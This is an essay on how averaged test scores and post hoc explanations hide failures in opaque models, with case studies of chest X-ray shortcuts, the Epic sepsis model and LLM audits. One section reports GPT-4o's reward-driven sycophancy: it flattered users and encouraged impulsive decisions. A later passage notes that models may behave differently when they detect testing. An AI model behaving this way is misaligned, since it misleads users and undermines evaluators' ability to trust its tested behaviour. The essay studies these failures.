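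Independent challenge tests the documentation, because someone who didn't build the model has to use it while the developers are still there to answer questions. It also leaves the bank with at least one more person who knows the model. But a useful challenger needs much the same skills as the developers, so organisations that are short of developers will be short of challengers too. Challengers can discover that nobody recorded the reason for a decision, but they can't always work out what the reason was. If the model is a neural network, they will understand its learned features no better than the people who trained it.

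### Does science need someone who understands the tool?

Challengers, auditors and successors, like scientists, have to rely on other people for part of what they know. Philosophers disagree about whether this reliance can extend to a tool that no one fully understands. Inkeri Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) starts from the widely held view that modern research depends on trust. A biologist who can't check a statistician's work has to trust the statistician to be honest and careful. This trust differs from mere reliance, such as a climber's reliance on a rope, because only people can betray it.

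Scientists have always used instruments they don't understand. According to Koskinen, this is acceptable as long as somebody else understands the instrument, can take responsibility for it and deserves trust. People who cross a bridge, for example, trust its engineers. An opaque AI model doesn't meet this condition, because even its developers can't fully grasp how it reaches its results. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism, which rests on evidence that a model is reliable, describes well how scientists use such models, but she objects that it deals only with reliance and leaves out who is responsible.

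Some philosophers suggest treating a scientist and an instrument as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. In one version of this idea, the scientist must be able to notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist will probably notice if an image classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may well miss a less obvious error that matters just as much. She concludes that the usual account of trust in science can't explain why it is acceptable for scientists to use such models, though she doesn't conclude that they should stop.

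In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Uwe Peters (2024) answers that Koskinen asks too much of responsible people. Much AI-based science uses models that people can read. Where it doesn't, people can take responsibility for a system without understanding every step inside it, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents don't know everything that goes on in a three-year-old's brain, yet they are usually liable for the damage the child does. Peters adds that Koskinen's condition could excuse companies too easily. If only someone who fully understands a model can be fully responsible for it, then nobody is fully responsible for an opaque one, although its developers chose how to build it and when to release it.

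The point about companies is strong, but the example of the child only partly supports it. Parents who pay for a broken window accept the cost of what their child did. They don't vouch for the truth of what the child says, and scientists who rely on a model need someone to vouch for its output.

In a second example, about claims, Peters argues that researchers can't fully observe their own thinking, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Koskinen had anticipated this objection and answered that scientists accept a conclusion because of reasons that others can examine, not because of what went on in a researcher's head. Peters responds that researchers often make up their reasons afterwards, much as people construct post hoc explanations for a model. But a reason found afterwards can still be a good one, just as a mathematical proof is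 valid however its author came to believe the theorem. A post hoc explanation of a network describes how the network may have reached its output, which is not in itself a reason to believe, for example, that a protein has the predicted shape.

Peters accepts that social epistemologists are right to be concerned, and wants developers and scientists to set up rules for recording a model's design choices, testing it for its particular use and having outsiders audit it. Shankar and colleagues' interviews with engineers suggest that even this weaker form of responsibility is hard to keep up. Developers can monitor and control a model only if they know what its alarms mean and what would happen if they removed a filter, and some of the engineers did not. A company can remain liable for a model long after the last person able to monitor it has left, and scientists who use the model then have nobody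 to ask whether a strange result is a discovery or a fault.

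## What good average scores can hide

When nobody can explain a model's strange result, people usually fall back on its test scores. An aggregate metric such as accuracy is a weighted average over slices, or subgroups of cases:

overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in slice i, and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on them. A small slice has a small weight, so a model can do very badly on it and still have a good average.

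Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual form of a disease. Model A gets 96% of the common cases right but only 40% of the unusual ones, while Model B gets 94.5% of each right.

| Model | Common cases (98% of patients) | Unusual cases (2%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 40% | 94.9% |
| B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Model A ranks higher, even though it makes about eleven times as many mistakes as Model B on the unusual cases. That ranking is right only if all mistakes do about the same harm. If a mistake on an unusual case does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as one on a common case, Model B is the better choice.

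Someone who knows only Model A's overall score also can't rule out that it gets every unusual case wrong. Mistakes on slice i make up pᵢ(1 − aᵢ) of all cases, which can't exceed the total error rate, and Model A's total error rate of 5.1% is high enough to include every unusual case. An overall score of 99.5% would guarantee at least 75% accuracy on this slice.

Measuring the slice separately is harder than it sounds. A test of 1,000 random cases will contain only about 20 unusual ones. If the model gets 8 of them right, the measured accuracy is 40%, but 20 cases are too few to trust that figure. A common formula for the range of plausible values is

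(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where q is the measured accuracy, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With q = 0.4 and n = 20, the range runs from about 22% to 61%. To know the figure to within five points, a tester would need about 370 unusual cases, and a random test set would have to contain some 18,000 cases to include that many. Collecting unusual cases on purpose is much cheaper, but someone first has to know that they form a group.

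### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several conditions that look different and carry different risks. Test data often don't record which condition each patient has, and without that information nobody can calculate a separate score for each condition.

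Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that other researchers had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each test-set X-ray of a collapsed lung.

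The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, in line with published results. It was 0.94 for patients already treated with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Drains appeared in 80% of cases, so treated patients dominated the overall score. They needed the diagnosis least, because a doctor had already found and treated the problem, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

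The network had probably learned, in part, to detect the tube. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, since collapsed lungs that doctors leave undrained could also be smaller and harder to see. But the low score matters to a hospital that wants to find untreated patients, whatever the cause.

In a second test, a network for detecting hip fractures had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but it found only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in one part of the neck of the thigh bone. The two lower percentages are based on few patients. The network missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of those were among the 81 in that part of the neck.

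Low scores matter less on some slices than on others. A third network, which sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because worn joints are rarely an important or unexpected finding. Part of the problem was that the original labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. A poor score on a slice can therefore come from the model, the labels, or the difficulty of the cases, and the score alone doesn't show which.

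### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and concluded in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that most of their success came from shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training and test data but not reliably elsewhere.

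The dataset followed the approach of earlier groups, combining 408 pictures of patients with COVID-19 from scientific articles and websites with more than 112,000 pictures of patients without it from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Testing on held-out pictures couldn't expose this, because they came from the same two sources.

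The networks did well on that test, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays and tested them on the first collection. They had expected these networks to generalise better, since the Spanish X-rays all came from one region, but performance dropped sharply again.

A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for less worrying reasons, so the researchers tested some of them. Simpler models did no better, which made it unlikely that the networks were too complex. The researchers also tested whether the drop occurred because patients in scientific articles were more visibly ill than those in Spain, some of whom had tested positive but had normal-looking lungs. The drop persisted when they counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

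Saliency maps suggested that the networks were using the edges of the pictures, the shoulders, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as the lungs. The letters had a different style in each source. The researchers took a picture of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, swapped the letters, and ran both through the network again. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first picture and rose by 13.85 for the second, much larger changes than those from swapping random patches of the same size. A fall of 5.63 divides the odds by about 280, enough to turn a prediction of 99% into one of 26%. These figures come from one pair of pictures, so they don't show how large the effect was on average, but they are strong evidence that the letters affected the network's predictions.

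Testing at another hospital is the usual protection against shortcuts, and it partly worked here. But some shortcuts work at several hospitals. Networks can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray taken at any hospital, and if more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that relies on patients' sex will do fairly well in both. Since half of the performance had disappeared and shortcuts like this probably explained some of the rest, DeGrave and colleagues attributed only a minority of the original performance to real signs of COVID-19.

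Later work has made some shortcuts easier to find before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes models that each look for one kind of shortcut. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets put together by medical professionals. It can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for. Adding more images doesn't reliably fix the problem, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. That paper names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically usable COVID-19 chest x-ray models.

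### Same training, different models

A shortcut in the data should affect every network trained on that data. But networks can also differ for reasons that no developer chose. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained networks many times with the same data, design and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines, for example, the starting weights. They compared the networks on the usual held-out test and on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular weakness.

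In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more on damaged ones.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
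| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

On pixelated pictures, most copies would fall between about 15% and 25%. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would hardly help, because that score had little or no relation to the scores on damaged pictures. This is underspecification, the drawback of the Rashomon effect. The larger the set of equally accurate models, the less developers can learn from the test score about which one they have.

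Underspecification doesn't explain most of the drop in the table. All 50 copies were much worse on pixelated pictures, and retraining would not have fixed that. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, the copies differed only about twice as much as on ordinary photographs.

The medical examples are weaker evidence of the same problem. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a network for skin conditions differed in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by an amount not easily explained by chance (p = 0.03), but the differences on three other skin types could have been noise. D'Amour and colleagues describe the skin results as exploratory.

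Their language experiments used BERT, then a widely used language model. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To look for a gender shortcut, the researchers took simple sentences about people in various professions, such as a doctor out walking. The models rated how similar each one was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man, and the researchers subtracted the second rating from the first.

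"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) tested 100 language models for gender stereotypes. Each model rated how similar a sentence about a doctor, for example, was to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. The difference between the two ratings should average about zero for a model that doesn't associate doctors with either sex. Across professions, the correlation between these differences and the actual share of women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. A company that trained one such model would have had little idea, from its accuracy, how strongly it relied on stereotypes.

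### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The networks in these studies were mostly research models, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already in use in hundreds of American hospitals when outsiders tested it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. The model, released in 2018 by the medical-records company Epic, recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour. It was a form of logistic regression rather than a neural network, and people could have read it if Epic had published it.

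One of Epic's customers was the University of Michigan's health system. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports, citing *Wired*, that Epic told customers the model was highly accurate but that nobody had independently validated it. Researchers at the university tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), using the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics.

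Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but said that its definition relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients. Two parties using different definitions can thus both calculate an average correctly and still disagree widely about how good a model is.

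Timing explains another part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model took account of things doctors do when they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics. Like chest drains, or asthma in the pneumonia data, these are traces of treatment. The model looked accurate because its overall score included many predictions that came too late to be useful.

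Performance also varied greatly between hospitals. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in very sick patients.

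Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was better than the first version at all four. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, it was still fairly accurate, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90. Even so, the score for a single hospital depends a good deal on how researchers calculate it.

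| Health system | AUC, one result per visit | AUC, every prediction counted | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.76 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.83 | 20% |

The last column shows patients the averages leave out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients may be among the sickest, and the model doesn't help them. False alarms also remain common. When the alarm is set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flags don't have sepsis.

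Wong, Currey and colleagues also caution that the alarm, once in use, may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### GPT-4o and flattery

An average can also hide a fault that affects most users, if none of the tests measures it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

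Such updates use reinforcement learning, in which each response gets several scores. These may measure correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the developers decide how much weight each one gets. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data.

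Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how adding a sensible signal can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins if only the main signal counts. With weights of 0.6 for the main signal and 0.4 for user approval, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favours flattery.

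OpenAI then reviewed the finished update. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and their reactions were compared with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written rules for model behaviour discourage it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

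The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, mainly because the users in the trial had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

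OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". The user trial was especially poor at catching the model's flattery, because the company had trained the model to win approval and then used approval to check the result. A model that flatters people will tend to do well in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

Since then, OpenAI has said it will test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. The account is OpenAI's own and its explanation of the cause is preliminary, but it is unusually frank in acknowledging that the vague objections were right despite the favourable measurements.

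### Right once and right every time

Models have improved a lot since these episodes, and the best ones now get nearly every question right on many tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently they get simple tasks right, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each containing four versions of one task that differ in details such as names or layout but should be equally hard.

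Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model got c of the six answers right, its ordinary score on the question is c/6. The stricter score is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. This is 1 if all six answers are right, one third if five are, and one fifteenth if four are. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the probability that all 16 answers for the family are right. If a model always answers three versions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its ordinary score for the family is 96%, but its strict score is 33%.

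| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Almost every model solved nearly every family at least once, so failures seldom meant that a model lacked the ability altogether. Refusals account for a small part of the gap. Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to answer 1.6% of the time, would have scored 67.4% if refusals and other non-answers had counted as correct.

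Random errors alone would produce some of the gap. A system that answered correctly 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 85% of the time. Diagnosis depends on whether the errors are random, and GPT-6.2 Astra's mostly aren't. It scores 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were random, it would score about 70% on the strict measure, which requires all 16 attempts to be right, but it scores 92.4%. It gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from answers that varied between attempts.

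The consistent errors don't follow the categories people would use to define slices. A model that failed one version of a task was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. Reviewers had checked that all four used the same logic and had clear answers. A separate score for spatial reasoning would have averaged the difficult version with three easy ones. There was a broader pattern, however, as errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

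These results exaggerate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The "simple" questions also caught out some people, who answered 90.8% of the original set correctly on one try without tools. The best models scored higher, and nobody tested whether people would get all 16 answers right. Scores are even harder to interpret for models that can tell they are being tested, because these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

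### Would better tests solve the problem?

Defenders of tested black-box models can reply that these are all faults of testing. Researchers could compare patients with and without drains, blur a photograph, or discard sepsis scores that came after a blood culture without understanding a network's features. The testing London demands, first at several clinics and then in a trial that measures patient outcomes, would probably have exposed the faults in the COVID-19 networks and the first sepsis model. Epic's second version also suggests that criticism based on tests can lead to a better model.

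The reply is largely right about faults that somebody can describe. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers state what they require of a model and design a stress test for each requirement. Developers can compare the model's performance on different groups, run it on data from a new source, or change one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the answer. A hospital that had required an X-ray model to ignore the letters on the image could have tested this in an afternoon. If a test reveals a difference between equally accurate copies of a model, the developer can choose the copy that does better on the test.

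Training can use the same knowledge. Group-robust methods replace the average error by the error on the worst group:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

where Lᵢ is the average error on group i. By this standard, Model B would easily beat Model A. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume developers know the groups or can approximate them, while in medical imaging the important failures often don't match the information that developers have. The usual practice is still to divide patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this can't reveal a weakness tied to properties of the image that no record mentions.

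Testing every possible slice isn't a solution. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,120 slices defined by three of them, such as women over 65 with diabetes. Many would contain hardly any test cases. Even if the model were equally accurate on every slice, checking each at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 450 false alarms.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered three ways to find unknown subgroups. Experts can list the important ones in advance and label the test data accordingly, but they will miss any they don't think of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list outdated. Someone can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Or a computer can group cases by their representations in the network and look for groups with many errors. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84%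 of cases in a group with few errors and only 17% in a group with many. For the limb X-rays, the groups had almost no relation to the known subgroups.

The third method is inherently limited because it relies on the network's own representation, and training tends to make a network discard differences that don't help with the task. If the network doesn't distinguish two kinds of tumour, their representations may be mixed together, and no grouping will separate the kind that it gets wrong. Methods that flag unusual inputs also have gaps, since they catch pictures that are very different from the training data but can miss small changes in how a machine takes the pictures.

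A higher average score limits how common a consistent failure can be. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, any group of cases it always gets wrong can make up at most 0.1% of cases like those in the test. This protects most users, but the errors could all fall on the same kind of patient, and the limit no longer applies if such patients become more common.

These episodes suggest that having knowledgeable people look at individual outputs is a good way to find faults that nobody has listed. A radiologist noticed the missing drains, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o although every measurement was good. Such reviews are slow, so a person can check only a small share of a model's outputs. The fault also has to be visible. Anyone who knows what a chest drain is can see one on an X-ray, but the radiologist might have looked at the same pictures for weeks without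 noticing that the network was responding to their sharpness.

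## Whether failures can be diagnosed without understanding the features

Researchers test diagnostic methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people or programs that don't know about it can work out what is wrong. The aim is to learn which steps of diagnosis a method works for: noticing a failure, finding the affected cases, explaining the cause, or repairing it. They have tested post hoc explanations, language models that query other models, and tools that read a network's activations.

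### How Shapley values share out a prediction

Many post hoc explanations are attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for one prediction. SHAP, a widely used software package, bases these shares on Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for fairly dividing a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose a black-box model predicts these risks of death:

| Patient | Predicted risk |
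|---|---|
| Younger, no fever | 10% |
| Older, no fever | 20% |
| Younger, fever | 14% |
| Older, fever | 40% |

We want to explain why an older patient with a fever gets 40% instead of the 10% that a younger patient without one would get. If we change the age first, the risk rises by 10 points, and adding the fever then raises it by another 20. If we add the fever first, it accounts for only 4 points and age for 26. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives age 18 points and fever 12. Together they make up the whole difference of 30 points. With more inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

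φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the prediction after changing only those inputs. Even 25 inputs form more than 33 million different sets, so SHAP usually approximates the average.

The shares add up correctly for this patient, but they don't determine what the model does for anyone else. A simpler model that always added 18 points for age and 12 for a fever would get the same explanation here. For a younger patient with a fever, the simpler model would predict 22%, while the original predicts 14%. A developer who saw only the explanation could not tell which model was in use, or which other patients it would get wrong.

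### Planted faults in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods on them, including one that approximates Shapley values. For images, these methods produce saliency maps, or heat maps.

In one test, the researchers put every bird in the training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could then sort pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the heat maps revealed this. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that gave all the credit to the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen of the 15 methods for making the maps scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

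The maps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). This is to be expected, because a dog occupies the same pixels whether its label is "dog" or "bird". In another test, they replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, and several methods still produced nearly the same maps. Some methods also produced similar maps for pictures of clothing whether the network had learned from clothing or from handwritten digits.

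The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. They firmly rejected the networks with random weights or mislabelled training data, mainly because the predictions were wrong. The network that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map. Some still recommended it, although most said the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. The testers could judge the predictions by looking at the dogs, which they could not have done with X-rays.

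### When nobody knows what to look for

Developers seldom know in advance which shortcut a model has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, partly with networks that estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a child before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays from other age groups and required the network's answer to change to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

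When the X-rays contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 against the ideal map. But they also partly highlighted it for a normal network that didn't rely on it (0.46 to 0.61), so a highlighted tag didn't prove that a network relied on it. When the X-rays had no tag, the maps didn't help detect the shortcut, because they can only highlight what is in the image. A third type of shortcut, a blurred background, was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. DeGrave and colleagues did find a shortcut with heat maps in their COVID-19 study, but it involved letters that were visible in the X-rays they examined.

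The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Without any explanation, they gave a faulty dog-breed classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. With any of three types of explanation, the median was 3. Only one group clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2. The researchers had warned this group about possible shortcuts, and its members used a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, which helped them confirm a suspicion they already had.

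*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of a model that relies on a shortcut with explanations of one that doesn't. This is a fair way to measure how much information an explanation contains, but a developer with a faulty model rarely has a version without the fault to compare it with.

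### Charts that people trust too much

Professionals can also miss a fault that is plainly visible in an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. Some participants saw SHAP charts of a black-box model, and the others saw the curves of a generalised additive model, which people can read directly.

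Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong when the predicted income jumped at age 38. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education. Attribution methods can split the credit between such duplicates, making each look less important than education really is. On average, participants found about 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

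In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as willing to call it ready for use. Overall, about two thirds rated it ready. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models. But few in either group said they were suspicious of the data or the model. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted such tools.

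### Auditing stroke models by queries alone

A language model can test another model far more patiently than a person looking at charts. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, examined how well this works with models that predict what happens to patients after a stroke. They used records from a large trial in the 1990s, with 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and weakness in an arm. For each of two outcomes (death, and death or dependency), they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three faulty copies of each of these eight models by adding a change δ to its output:

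f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

where f is the original model's log odds for patient x.

| Type of flaw | How they planted it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Subtract 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost part of their field of vision |
| Reversal | Subtract twice the effect of a known risk factor | Older age lowers the predicted risk of death |
| Step | Add or subtract 1 above a cut point | Risk drops suddenly when systolic blood pressure exceeds 179 |

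These are large changes. Subtracting 1 from the log odds turns a 20% risk into 8%, and adding 1 turns it into 40%.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to generate made-up patients and collect the model's predictions for them, but it could not see the model's weights or the planted flaw. A typical run took 16 minutes. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the answers before the first run, and a program applied them.

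GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models. The three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the effective sample is 24 models rather than 72 independent trials, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial perception. This was the smallest effect they reversed. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem listed.

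Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but the prompt asked it to look for the same three kinds of flaw. The study is therefore strong evidence that queries can expose a large flaw when its kind is known in advance. It doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do without being told which kinds to look for.

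GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed the check, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures described something real but small. Models built from decision trees predict in steps. If many trees split patients at age 70, for example, the predicted risk jumps slightly there. GPT-6 Astra reported many such jumps with the sizes it had measured, but a jump had to change the average log odds by at least 0.25 to pass. The small jumps had a median size of 0.15, which raises a 20% risk to about 22.5%.

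| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present on average, but too small | 412 |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

Liu and Yang divided the failures into these groups after seeing the results. They couldn't find 164 of the reports in the model, or 15% of those they checked, and some of these 164 may be true of a very specific type of patient.

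A hospital would still have to sort through the list. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems for the eight sound models (17 per run on average) than for the faulty ones (10), and it listed none in only 3 of the 24 runs on sound models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of the other 21 runs. The top item is a good guide to the fault in a model known to be faulty, but a poor guide to whether a model is faulty. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report on the model before a person reads it.

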